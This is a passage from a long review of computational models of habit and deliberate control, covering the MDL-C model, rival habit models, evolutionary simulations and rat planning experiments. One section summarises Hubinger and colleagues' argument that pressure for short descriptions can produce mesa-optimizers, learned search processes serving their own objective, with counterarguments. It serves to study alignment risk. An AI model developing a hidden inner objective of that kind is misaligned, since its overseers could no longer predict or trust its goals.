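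This match is indirect, because Moskovitz and colleagues compared the agent's curve with one from an earlier model, in *Habits without values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019), and not with measurements from animals. Contingency degradation also lets the agent learn from the new rewards as they arrive. The stricter devaluation test does not, but it is not among the main MDL-C simulations.

### A shortcut behind a careful answer

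The last simulation used Binz and colleagues' choice task. In conditions that suited one-reason decision making, the MDL-C agent relied on a single attribute, as people had. Its control policy must therefore have adopted this shortcut too.

When the researchers reduced the penalty for divergence relative to reward, the control policy weighed the attributes more evenly, while the default policy kept to the shortcut. The divergence between them rose when the agent made a choice that the shortcut would not have produced. Similarly, brain-imaging studies have found more activity in areas linked to conflict detection when people resist a tempting intuitive answer. How much people use the shortcut also depends on the payoffs, which fits the agent's response to the lower relative penalty.

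Of all the simulations, this one comes closest to reflection overruling intuition. The result depends heavily on the size of the penalty for divergence. The agent's two networks do much the same thing when the penalty is heavier, but a lighter penalty gives the agent a crude process and a more thorough one.

### How much does the resemblance prove?

Nearly all the matches are qualitative. For example, the agent slows down on the same trials as people do, but the researchers did not try to predict by how many milliseconds. Many models can get the direction of an effect right, so a qualitative match rules out few of them.

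The researchers also chose which findings to simulate, which invites the charge that they picked easy targets. They reply that each finding is fundamental in its own field, that earlier modelling work had targeted the same findings, and that nobody tuned the agent's behaviour to fit them. This answers the charge well, but it answers worries about the design of the tasks less fully. The researchers knew the human results when they decided how often the agent would practise word reading and when they added cued swaps to the two-step task.

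The most important omission is task switching, which is one of the main things cognitive control is for. People respond more slowly just after they change tasks, even with time to prepare, and returning to the more practised task often slows them more than leaving it. A simple pull towards habit should have the opposite effect, by making the practised task easier to return to. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that models of these effects need a detailed account of how working memory changes from moment to moment, which MDL-C does not attempt. They reasonably suggest adding finer time steps to MDL-C and testing it again.

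The best argument for the simulations is their breadth. Moskovitz and colleagues know of no earlier model that covers findings from all three fields, and a single objective that produces so many effects is more impressive than a separate model for each. Sandbrink and Summerfield call the theory promising and accept that it captures a range of standard findings, though they reviewed the work and did not test it. But the agent learned each task separately, so no single trained agent had to show all the effects.

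### Could repetition alone explain habits?

*Habits without values* offers a simpler explanation for several of the same findings. In this model, an action becomes habitual because the animal has recently taken it, and reward plays no direct part. In its simplest form, the rule for the strength h of a habit in a particular situation is

$$h(a) \leftarrow h(a) + \alpha\,\big[x(a) - h(a)\big],$$

where x(a) is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others, and α is a learning rate. If a habit starts at 0.5 and α is 0.1, ten repetitions raise it to about 0.83. Reward matters only indirectly, because a goal-directed process seeks it and so causes the repetition. The model reproduces perseveration and the insensitivity of habits to both devaluation and contingency degradation. It also accounts for the way that different schedules of reward speed up or slow down the formation of habits.

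Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that early psychologists, including William James, thought habits came from repetition, whether or not a reward followed. If those psychologists were right, the model-free pattern in the two-step task is not a habit. The carefully chosen settings would then have put the wrong behaviour in MDL-C's default policy, and the settings that produced a repetitive default policy would be more realistic.

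Research on people supports a role for repetition. In one task designed by Nebe and colleagues, participants followed instructions about what to choose and received no external reward. The choices they had made more often still became stronger habits. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also found a bias towards repeated actions that did not depend directly on past rewards. This bias weakened goal-directed control as repetition increased.

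Evidence from rats is less favourable. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes an experiment in which rats learned two sequences of actions that earned different outcomes. The individual responses seemed habitual, since neither devaluation nor contingency degradation affected them. Yet the rats performed a whole sequence less when its outcome lost value or no longer depended on it. If chunking turns sequences into habits, those habits remain sensitive to the outcome's value. Alternatively, the rats may have used habitual movements to pursue a goal, in which case repetition could still explain the movements.

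MDL-C can accommodate the results on repetition because its default policy learns from the control policy's behaviour, not from reward. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the two models are closely related. Both also fit a recent finding that dopamine signals in a rear part of the mouse striatum tracked the difference between expected and actual actions rather than between expected and actual rewards.

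The two models differ in what the habit copies. Suppose the control policy gives a left turn a probability of 0.7, but the agent happens to turn right. The repetition rule strengthens the habit of turning right, while MDL-C's default policy moves towards a probability of 0.7 for turning left. A chance run of right turns should therefore strengthen a habit under the repetition rule but have little effect on MDL-C's default policy.

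The two models also make different predictions about how a rule's complexity affects habit formation. In the earlier example of two lamps, suppose some people learn to press left when the first lamp is on, and others learn to press left when the lamps match. If each combination of lamps counts as a separate situation, the repetition model predicts that equal practice should make the two rules equally habitual. MDL-C implies that the matching rule should become habitual more slowly, or never, because its description is longer. An experiment comparing the two rules would test the new part of the theory.

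### Habits as a first guess

A second rival treats habits as a starting point for planning. Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, gave a simulated robot an intention, a set of four numbers that a shared network turns into movement. Habit supplies a range of plausible intentions (the prior) based on what the robot sees, regardless of its goal. Planning searches for a second range (the posterior) by repeatedly adjusting the intention until the robot's internal model predicts a view that matches the goal, while a KL penalty keeps the result close to the habit.

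The robot then averages the two, giving more weight to whichever is more certain:

$$z = \frac{z_h/\sigma_h^2 + z_g/\sigma_g^2}{1/\sigma_h^2 + 1/\sigma_g^2},$$

where z_h and z_g are the habitual and goal-directed intentions and σ measures the uncertainty of each. If the plan's σ is twice the habit's, the habit gets 80% of the weight. The robot stops searching once the combined intention is certain enough, so a strong habit may leave it with only one round of search. Unlike MDL-C, this model has a rule that determines how much the agent deliberates.

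Han and colleagues tested the robot in a T-shaped maze, which it viewed through a simulated all-round camera. The left exit initially gave more reward. With training, the habit's uncertainty fell faster than the plan's, so the habit was given more weight and the robot needed fewer rounds of search. The researchers then changed the goal to the right exit and watched the first two trials, using 50 simulated robots for each length of training. Robots trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps before the change switched towards the right exit, but far fewer did after 160,000 or 320,000 steps. Some robots set off towards the old exit and then turned back, as someone driving to a new office might start towards the old one.

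The robot's rule for stopping its search shares a weakness with the trigger that Keramati and colleagues proposed. The rule depends directly on how certain the two intentions are, and only indirectly on whether they agree, so a habit with high certainty can end the search too early just when the goal has changed.

When the robots kept learning after the left exit stopped giving a reward, those trained longer again took longer to adapt. Habit was only part of the reason. The habit's uncertainty rose after the change, and the robots relied more on planning, but the planning system was also slow to adjust. If the same is true of animals, persisting with a behavior after long training is not always a sign that habit controls it.

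Habits also helped the robots plan. In another experiment, both exits gave equal rewards, so the robots learned habits that could lead to either. The researchers then stopped all learning and set new goals, such as reaching the middle of the maze or seeing as much red as possible. The robots usually succeeded because the KL penalty limited their search to actions similar to their habits. The same limit makes it hard for them to reach places their habits have never covered.

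Engineers have used a related idea to speed up planning. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) trains a fast policy that can act without the slow planner. The policy proposes typically five actions, and a learned critic picks the best. This process is habitual in that it needs no planning, but Miller and colleagues would not call it a habit because it still compares values.

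Han and colleagues decided in advance which system would receive the goal, how the search would work, and how the two intentions would combine. Their model explains how habits and plans could interact, but they built in a division that MDL-C had to learn.

An experiment could distinguish the two models by silencing the habit system only during the test, after long training and a change of goal. In Han and colleagues' model, the habit contributes directly to each action, so behaviour should become more goal-directed at once. In MDL-C, the default policy acts only through training, so silencing it should leave the next action unchanged and only speed up later learning. Permanent damage before training is less informative, because both models predict that it makes behaviour more flexible.

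### Do the same people rely on habit in every task?

If one mechanism with the same settings served every task, people's scores on those tasks should be correlated. Someone with a heavy penalty for departing from the default policy would show strong Stroop interference, avoid demanding tasks, persist with old responses and use shortcuts. But the brain might solve the same kind of problem separately in several circuits, each with its own settings. The scores could then be unrelated even though the same principle explained them all.

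Most of the evidence is against a single group of settings. *Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability* (Hedge, Powell and colleagues, 2021) analysed seven datasets in which people did two or more conflict tasks, including versions of the Stroop task. It used a model to separate conflict processing from other influences, such as general speed. Measures of conflict processing correlated at less than 0.05 between tasks, while processing speed was consistently related across them. Nebe and colleagues likewise found no overlap among six laboratory measures of habit, which included devaluation, contingency degradation and a two-step task. None was associated with the everyday habits that people reported.

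Some studies do find links between planning and other cognitive abilities. In *Neurocognitive basis of model-based decision making and its metacontrol in childhood*, children who planned more tended to have better working memory (a correlation of 0.25) and to slow down less when switching tasks (−0.30). But children who adjusted their planning more to what was at stake tended, if anything, to show more Stroop interference, which is hard to explain if control is a single ability.

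Studies of demand avoidance have produced conflicting results. *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* found that, among about 50 people, those who avoided demanding tasks reported less self-control (−0.38) and chose delayed rewards less often (−0.49). *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* found no relation between avoidance and people's general willingness to invest mental effort, and only a weak one with cognitive ability.

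Low correlations can also result from poor measurement, and *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* warns that many control tasks measure individuals unreliably. The expected correlation between two scores is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}.$$

If both tasks have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.3, and an observed correlation of 0.05 would imply a true correlation of only 0.1. Noise would therefore have to be severe to hide a strong correlation, though it could hide a moderate one.

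These studies weaken the idea that one shared mechanism produces all the effects. They cannot refute MDL-C, because the theory does not specify whether a person has one group of settings or many. A more direct test would estimate each person's settings from the Stroop task and use them to predict that person's choices in the two-step task. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, or to have tested MDL-C's predictions with new behavioural data.

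## Does pressure for short descriptions favour habits or search?

In MDL-C, a penalty on description length produces habits. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues that the same pressure can favour search. If training favours short programs, it may produce a mesa-optimizer, a program that considers possible actions and chooses whichever best serves an objective. Such a program can be short because it works out what to do instead of storing every response, just as one map can replace a long list of memorised turns.

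### Storing moves or finding them

Suppose an agent has to find its way out of 1,000 mazes, each with 100 cells and one exit, and can see a plan of the maze it is in. There are four possible moves, so recording the best move from one cell takes 2 bits, and a list covering every cell of every maze takes 200,000 bits. A program that reads the plan and searches for the shortest route might take 4,000 bits, however many mazes there are. At that size, the program is shorter than the list once there are more than 20 mazes.

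Pressure for short descriptions can favour search even when an agent trains on a single maze, if the maze is large. Hubinger and colleagues point out that turn-by-turn directions for a long and complicated maze may take more bits than a general method for solving mazes. Training on that one maze could then produce a program that solves all mazes.

MDL-C's default policy can also be a simple rule that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the rule "head for the exit and ignore the walls" takes 100 bits to describe and gives the best move in 70% of cells. If the code assigns a probability of 0.7 to the rule's choice and 0.1 to each of the three alternatives, recording the best moves takes another 1.36 bits per cell on average.

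| Number of mazes | List of moves (bits) | Rough rule plus corrections (bits) | Search program (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **200** | 236 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 2,000 | **1,457** | 4,000 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 13,668 | **4,000** |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 135,778 | **4,000** |

These sizes are invented, but the pattern explains much of the conflict. A rough habit gives the shortest description when there is little behaviour to describe, and search gives the shortest when there is a lot of varied behaviour. The MDL-C simulations used small tasks. For example, Moskovitz and colleagues say that model-free choice was simpler than planning in one task, which is plausible with only two rockets and two planets to keep track of. Running each network once per step also left little room for a long search.

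Hubinger and colleagues describe the effect of variety with a toy model. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training supplies P bits in total, and the agent faces N situations that each need a completely different policy. Producing an agent that can do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) bits of training. The best amount of search is

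$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right].$$

Training must divide its remaining effort among all N situations, while the agent can apply its whole search to the one it is in. Learning to search one bit further is therefore worthwhile if it takes fewer than N bits of training. In noughts and crosses, a few simple rules are enough for perfect play, so search adds nothing. Chess has far too many positions for that, and the best programs of the time combined built-in search with learned heuristics. However, the model exaggerates the advantage of search, because real situations overlap and one stored rule can often cover many of them.

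### What running time changes

The table does not include running time. The list needs one look-up per move, but the search program may examine up to 100 cells. Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on length to encourage learned search and a penalty on running time to discourage it, because the running-time penalty would cause more of the computation to be done during training.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin combined length and time in one measure, which Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write as

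$$Kt(x) = \min_p \big\{\, |p| + \log t(p,x) \,\big\},$$

where |p| is the length of program p in bits, t(p,x) is the number of steps it takes to produce x, and the logarithm is to base 2. The logarithm comes from a way of finding programs by trying them all. In round i, a computer runs every program of up to i bits, giving each one 2^(i−|p|) steps. An extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time, so it delays the program's discovery as much as doubling its running time would.

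Levin's measure hardly penalises search. Examining 100 cells adds 6.6 bits, and examining a million would add only 20, so the search program still scores far better than the list. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) treats Levin's measure as one point on a continuum of measures that weight length and the logarithm of time differently. The list would score better only if the logarithm of time had about 29,500 times the weight it has in Levin's measure.

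But if an agent loses reward with every second of thought, as in the trigger rule of Keramati and colleagues, a search that takes 100 times as long loses 100 times as much reward. The logarithm greatly understates this difference.

Penalising time also gives an agent a reason to learn. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) study problems whose answers the solver can check, such as finding a route to an exit. With unlimited time, a solver needs no experience because it can try every possible answer. If a route has 20 moves and each move has four options, there are about 1.1 trillion possible routes. If experience rules out two of the four options at every step, about a million routes remain, and the search is about a million times shorter. Achille and Soatto prove that the base-2 logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that past data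 share with the solution, which is 20 bits in this example.

They conclude that such a solver should retain as much from its training as it can, since a fact that was useless in training may shorten a later search. This only seems to contradict the case for a compressed default policy, because the risks differ. A bad habit in MDL-C pulls the control policy towards the wrong action, but a solver that can check a bad suggestion only loses time.

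### Storing the common cases

An agent can also store some answers and search for the rest. Suppose ten of the 1,000 mazes account for 90% of the agent's moves. Storing the best moves for those ten takes 2,000 bits, and recording which mazes they are takes about 100 more.

| Method | Length (bits) | Cells examined per move, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Store all the mazes | 200,000 | 1 |
| Search every time | 4,000 | up to 100 |
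| Store ten mazes and search the others | 6,100 | up to 10.9 |

Let c be the penalty, in bits, for each cell examined per move on average, and assume that every search examines all 100 cells. Searching every time is best if c is below about 24, and storing everything is best if it is above about 19,600. The mixture is best across the wide range in between. In general, an answer is worth storing alongside a search program if

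$$c\,p\,s > b,$$

where p is how often the agent needs the answer, s is the number of steps that storing it saves, and b is the number of bits it takes up. Levin's measure would not favour the mixture here, because it would count the saving in time as about 3 bits and the extra length as 2,100.

The mixture depends on some mazes being much more common than others. If all 1,000 were equally common, the agent would do best to search in every maze when c was below about 1,980 and to store every answer when c was higher. The agent must also be able to recognise a stored maze without a long search, and its search must work in the rare mazes. Finally, the stored answers must stay correct. If someone moves the exit of a familiar maze, the agent will follow its stored moves to the old exit, much as a habit persists after devaluation.

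This gives the agent a fast process for familiar cases, a slow one for unfamiliar cases, and a trigger, which MDL-C lacks. Unlike the habits in MDL-C, these habits make the agent's total description longer, and the agent keeps them because they save time. The calculation assumes that both methods are available and does not explain how an agent would acquire the search program.

### How might search develop?

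In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, Ruthenis imagines how planning could develop from stored responses. An agent learning a platform game begins with simple rules, such as jumping when a projectile approaches. If the height of its jump varies between levels, it can learn a fixed way to adjust those rules. But if each level may include or omit any of ten abilities, there are 1,024 combinations, and memorising an adjustment for each becomes impractical. The agent then needs to work out the adjustments itself, which requires some internal standard of success. It first tests them in the game, later in an internal model where mistakes are harmless, and eventually it uses that model to plan.

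The plans then compete with the old rules for control. Ruthenis expects planning to win in complex environments because it can adapt to situations the rules don't cover, but calls this whole account highly speculative. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes a similar sequence and emphasises the intermediate stage, when a new planner would still be worse than the old instincts at most things. The system would have to learn when to use each, and an AI might show something like human weakness of will. On this account, the system might have two processes only temporarily, because one developed before the other. The maze calculation, however, suggests why some stored responses might survive even after the planner has become good.

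People may appear to plan far ahead while mostly repeating what they have learned from others. Someone who books a train a month ahead may have picked up the practice socially, without ever searching through possible futures. The practice is hard to learn from one's own rewards because the benefit arrives weeks after the booking, but people could learn it from their culture if cultures tend to preserve practices that work. This idea rests largely on introspection, but if it is right, people are weaker evidence that stored responses naturally develop into a general planner.

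### Does ordinary training favour short programs?

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) accepts that a search program can be short but doubts that this matters in current machine learning. Very short programs can be very slow. For example, a short program can sort a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order, but this takes an average of 3.6 million shuffles for ten different items. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, and training favours weights that use it well. Search would use computation that could run a better set of heuristics, and Vendrov thinks the pressure towards short descriptions is far too weak to make up for this.

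Vendrov makes an exception for tasks like randomised mazes, which offer few shortcuts. The post also lists two further arguments for search from John Wentworth, a researcher who thinks an explicit search with a simple objective is much more compact than a collection of responses to particular situations. First, some heuristics can guide many different searches. In a maze, an agent can ignore the walls to get the straight-line distance to the exit, and trying nearer cells first often shortens the search. Second, search can call itself, as when an agent looks for a route to a door and then from there to the exit.

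Part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov means evaluating many candidates before choosing one, while Wentworth means any general method for solving problems. A system could therefore satisfy Wentworth's definition while examining few complete plans.

Ordinary training has no direct penalty on description length, but it usually includes weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights at each update. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a connection between the two for networks that apply the same weights repeatedly in a loop and store each weight with fixed precision. If the shortest program for a function has K bits, the smallest total size of the weights that can compute it approaches

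$$\frac{K}{\log_2 K}$$

in suitable units, as K grows. The logarithm appears because a network can store information in which of its weights are zero as well as in their values. If we apply the formula to the maze example, encoding a 4,000-bit search program takes about 330 units of weight, while encoding 200,000 bits of stored moves takes about 11,400. Small weights would then favour search.

This weakens Vendrov's objection for looped networks, but only for the best possible solution. Musat does not show that training would find that solution. The result also does not account for running time, so the favoured program might be very slow.

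In networks without loops, however, favouring small weights would discourage long computations as well as long descriptions. Musat describes a 2025 proof by Jacot about residual networks, which pass their input through a fixed series of layers. It relates how small the network's weights can be to the size of the smallest logical circuit for the same function. Such a circuit has no loops, so each repeated step of a search generally needs its own components. Language models that write out their reasoning are closer to the looped case, because they apply the same weights again for each new piece of text.

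Even if training favours simple solutions, they may not work on new problems. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys explanations for why neural networks generalise, and finds that many rely on a preference for simplicity without proving that it helps. Classical learning theory proves that simplicity helps, but it measures the simplicity of a whole class of models, while the newer explanations concern individual models. Musat partly fills this gap for looped networks by deriving bounds on generalisation from the size of the weights. The survey also describes research that traces the preference for simplicity to a common component of neural networks, and finds that it suits classifying images better than learning from tables of data.

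## Would evolution keep both processes, and do other animals have them?

Natural selection, like ordinary training, has no explicit penalty on description length. But it adds competition between animals, which the earlier models leave out. An animal that stops to think loses time and may also lose its meal to a faster rival.

### A race for food

Tomlin, Rand and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control*, simulated populations of agents that live by finding food. Each agent uses a fixed amount of energy at every step and finds food with probability R, the richness of the environment. Eating restores energy, but each mouthful restores less than the one before. An agent acting automatically eats everything it finds. An agent acting under control works out the best amount to eat now and stores the rest. If one of each kind reaches the same food at the same time,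 the automatic agent takes it all.

A simple example, separate from the simulations, shows how the value of control depends on competition. Suppose that eating x units of food restores √x units of energy. Eating a four-unit find at once restores 2 units, while eating one unit a day for four days restores 4, so foresight doubles the find's value. Suppose also that a rival contests a share q of finds. If every rival is automatic, a controlled agent loses every contested find and gains 4(1 − q) per find on average, while an automatic agent wins half of them and gains 2 − q. Control is then better only if q is below two-thirds. If every rival is controlled, control is better whenever some finds are uncontested.

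In the simulations, each agent inherited a probability C of acting under control. Agents with more energy had more offspring, and 5% of offspring had a C that differed from their parent's by 0.02. Every population began with C at zero. After 100,000 generations, large populations relied more on automatic processing than small ones because their members competed more often. Richer environments had the same effect, since saving food matters less when there is plenty. At some population sizes, the richer environments produced a stable mixture in which agents acted sometimes automatically and sometimes under control.

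Tomlin and colleagues then let the population grow when its members had energy to spare. Where growth was easy, small populations evolved a high level of control and grew, but the resulting crowding brought automatic processing back. Where growth was difficult, small populations died out before control could spread, while larger ones lasted long enough to evolve almost complete control.

In a third set of simulations, 10,000 agents could enrich their environment if they had both spare energy and a high level of control, as people did by inventing irrigation. When the environment started out moderately rich, control rose and fell in repeated cycles. Control made food plentiful, which made foresight less valuable, so automatic processing spread until the environment became poor again.

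The cycles also appeared when the amount that automatic agents ate could evolve to suit the environment, so these results don't depend on automatic agents being greedy. The results did require automatic agents to be fast enough to win more than half of their contests with controlled ones.

The simulations show when selection would preserve both processes if both already exist. They don't show selective deliberation, because each agent's C was fixed for life and an agent was as likely to think about an easy choice as a hard one. The model doesn't include compression.

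### Why control can undermine itself

Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making*, found similar cycles using differential equations. Rand, Tomlin and colleagues (2017), in *Cyclical population dynamics of automatic versus controlled processing*, then reduced the argument to two equations that don't include food.

Let x be the fraction of the population that is controlled. A controlled agent earns 1 − c − w(1 − x), where c is a fixed penalty for thinking and w is the extra loss it would suffer if everyone else were automatic. An automatic agent earns 1 − p, where p measures how much worse automatic choices turn out. The more successful type spreads:

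$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,\big[p - c - w(1-x)\big].$$

Meanwhile, controlled agents gradually make the world safer for everyone, which lowers p:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{(1-x) - p}{\tau},$$

where τ is the delay before the environment catches up. The table uses the values c = 0.5 and w = 0.15 from one of the simulations, and assumes that the environment has already caught up.

| Population | Controlled agent earns | Automatic agent earns | Which type spreads |
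|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all automatic | 0.35 | 0 | controlled |
| 41% controlled | 0.41 | 0.41 | neither |
| Almost all controlled | 0.50 | 1.00 | automatic |

Every agent would gain more in a population where all agents used deliberate control than at the balance point. But an automatic agent that entered such a population would benefit from the safe environment without using resources to deliberate, and would gain twice as much as its neighbours.

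Whether the population settles at the balance point depends on the delay. Cycles begin when τ exceeds

$$\tau^* = \frac{(1-w)^2}{c\,w\,(1-c-w)},$$

which is about 27.5 for the values in the table. Rand and colleagues set τ to 50 and found cycles that never died away. As control spreads, controlled agents meet fewer automatic rivals, so control becomes more profitable still. If the environment responds slowly, control goes well past the balance point before its advantage disappears, and automatic processing later overshoots in the same way. If w is zero, control does not reinforce its own growth in this way, and the two types settle into a stable mixture.

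Cycles also appeared in five more complicated versions, including one with 100 agents that each used both processes. In one version, cycles could occur even when controlled agents profited from automatic ones, for example by selling them unhealthy food, as long as the environment responded quickly.

This robustness has little to do with thinking. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* treats the model as a special case of a general theory in which strategies alter a shared environment. Any costly behaviour that slowly improves conditions for everyone could produce similar cycles. Rand and colleagues suggest a link between such cycles and the collapse of past civilisations, but call the historical evidence suggestive at best.

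An earlier model by Bear and Rand comes closer to selective deliberation. As Rand and colleagues describe it, agents play games in which cooperating benefits them only if the players' choices have future consequences. The designers let each agent either act without checking which sort of game it is in or give up a varying amount of payoff to find out, and evolution determines when agents check. If games with future consequences are common enough, agents evolve to cooperate automatically and to check only when they would lose little by checking. They switch to selfish play if the check shows that the game is a single encounter.

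### One mixed animal or two specialists?

A population could keep both processes without any individual having both. If 40% of the population's decisions are controlled, every agent might use control 40% of the time, or four agents in ten might use it all the time and the rest never.

Mosleh, Kyker and colleagues (2020), in *Globalization and the rise and fall of cognitive control*, found conditions that lead to each outcome. They placed 100 agents in a ring, with one neighbour on each side, and gave every agent its own probability of using control. They varied whether agents copied successful neighbours or successful agents anywhere, whether agents interacted locally or globally, and whether an agent's environment was shaped by the behaviour of nearby agents or of the whole population. They ran all eight combinations for 80,000 generations.

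With local environments and no delay, nearly every agent used a similar mixture of the two processes, and the variance in their probabilities of control was at most 0.008. With a shared environment and local contact, the variance was between 0.17 and 0.18, not far from the maximum of 0.25, which would require half the population to be wholly automatic and half wholly controlled. A population can reach a balance of automatic and controlled specialists more easily when everyone faces the same environment than when conditions differ from place to place.

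A shared environment also lowered the average level of control, because automatic agents everywhere benefited from improvements that controlled agents had made. Wider contact also lowered control if automatic agents harmed controlled ones, but could raise it if automatic agents helped them. When the environment responded slowly, learning from the whole population made the cycles larger, because agents all changed strategy at about the same time. If control disappeared everywhere at once, no isolated group would be left to bring it back.

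All these models give automatic processing an advantage in speed or effort, so they support the explanation based on limited resources. But the size of that advantage is an assumption in each model, and we don't know how large it has been for any real species. Evidence from living animals has to come from experiments on individuals.

### Does practice make a habit?

For the devaluation test, experimenters can make the food unattractive by pairing it with poison or by letting the animal eat its fill beforehand. They withhold the food during the test because an animal that tasted it again could learn from the bad experience, which would weaken even a habit. Keramati and colleagues credit Adams with first finding that long training makes rats insensitive to devaluation.

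The effect of training is less regular than this suggests. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* compared rats after two, eight and 16 training sessions, using feeding to devalue the food. Of these, only the rats with 16 sessions pressed the lever less when the food was devalued. Rats trained for longer were also insensitive to devaluation, as in the classic experiments, but the insensitivity early in training fits poorly with the usual account, in which behaviour is goal-directed first and habitual later. A rat that has barely learned what its lever does may press for some simpler reason, so failing the test does not by itself show that practice has formed a habit.

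Long practice also does not always remove sensitivity to a reward's current value. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for alcohol less if they had just had access to it, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100. Some rats became less sensitive with further training, but others became more sensitive or hardly changed. The number of presses determined how often these rats earned alcohol, and a close link between effort and reward may help to keep behaviour goal-directed.

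The evidence from people is weaker still. Tricomi's study found more habitual responding after three days of training than after one, but later studies have struggled to repeat this result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits by experiment, including attempts to repeat Tricomi's procedure with the same two snacks. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money, because experimenters can't force people to eat until they lose interest in the food. They also found no effect of longer training.

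Some researchers suspect that people in these tasks form habits so quickly that further practice has no added effect. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues instead attribute most of the supposed habits to incomplete devaluation. If they are right, these human experiments provide little evidence that practice moves control from one process to the other.

The case for two processes in rats rests more on the brain lesions described earlier, which can make behaviour goal-directed or habitual after the same amount of training. An animal could pass the devaluation test without deliberating at length, and the test doesn't show whether compression formed the habit.

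### Rats that plan

In *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*, Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017) adapted the two-step task so that rats could make many planned choices in a session. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes the procedure in detail. A rat pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One choice opens the left outcome port 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time, and the other choice does the reverse. Each outcome port gives water either 80% or 20% of the time, and these probabilities swap without warning.

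To do well, a rat must keep track of which outcome port is better and choose the port that usually opens it. The rats' choices after wins and losses largely matched the pattern expected of a planner in the human version of the task.

When Miller and colleagues then silenced the dorsal hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, the rats relied less on planning. Brain scans of people can't provide this kind of causal evidence. But hippocampal damage usually has little effect on the devaluation test, apart from some effects early in training. So even within one species, two standard measures of goal-directed behaviour depend partly on different brain areas.

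There is also a simpler explanation for the rats' choices. The links between choices and outcome ports stayed fixed for each rat, so a well-practised animal could have learned four responses:

| What happened last time | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Left-hand port gave water | the one that usually opens the left |
| Left-hand port gave nothing | the one that usually opens the right |
| Right-hand port gave water | the one that usually opens the right |
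| Right-hand port gave nothing | the one that usually opens the left |

A rat that followed this list would appear to plan without predicting anything. Rats can learn such a list through reward alone, and long training gives them time to do so. A better test would be to reverse the links and check whether the rats adapted before they had time to learn four new responses.

Miller's rats showed little sign of model-free choice, unlike most people in the human version of the task. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* notes that the rats' much longer training may explain the difference. If so, practice made their behaviour look more planned, whereas in the lever experiments it is supposed to make behaviour less planned.

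Other versions of the task give more mixed results. In *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, a combination of model-based and model-free learning fitted the animals' choices. *Neurochemical and Behavioral Dissections of Decision-Making in a Rodent Multistage Task* (Groman, Massi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a task that measures the two influences separately. The MDL-C simulations showed that a single agent could produce such a mixture, so we can't tell from choices alone how many processes a rat has.

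### Stopping to look both ways

Rats running through a maze sometimes pause at a junction and look from one path to the other. Psychologists in the 1930s called this vicarious trial and error, suggesting that the rat was trying out the paths in its head. *Vicarious trial and error* (Redish, 2016) connects this idea with a 2007 discovery about place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. While a rat pauses, cells that represent the paths ahead fire in alternation, as if the rat were considering each path in turn.

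The timing of these pauses is the best evidence for selective deliberation in animals. *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony* describes experiments in which rats paused often until they found the reward, and less often afterwards. When the experimenters moved the reward, the rats paused more again. According to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, rodents also pause when two outcomes are close in value or when the evidence conflicts, but stop pausing when a simple rule such as "always turn left at this cue" is enough.

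This pattern fits the trigger rule of Keramati and colleagues well, and a spatial-maze version of the two-step task gives further support. Hasz and Redish (2018) report that rats paused less at the first junction as they repeated the same choice. Their *Corrigendum* corrects the original abstract, which reported an increase. At the second junction, pausing did not change with repetition and rose only after an unexpected transition.

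People do something similar. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, people moved through a virtual world and accepted or skipped offers of films or sweets. When an offer was near the limit of what they would accept, they took longer, paused longer and turned further from side to side.

It is harder to show that the pause improves the choice. *Flexible decision-making is related to strategy learning* found that rats' pauses were followed by correct choices far more often than by wrong ones. But rats that are starting to understand a task might both pause more and choose better, without one causing the other. In principle, a pause could also occur when two learned responses of similar strength compete, so that the animal turns one way and then the other without picturing where either path leads.

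The alternating activity of place cells is evidence against that simpler account, and a lesion study provides some further evidence. In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) damaged the hippocampus in rats that had to find a reward whose location kept changing. The damaged rats chose less accurately, and they no longer paused more before finding the reward than after. However, damage to spatial memory could also explain this, because a rat that forgets where the reward was is as uncertain after finding it as before.

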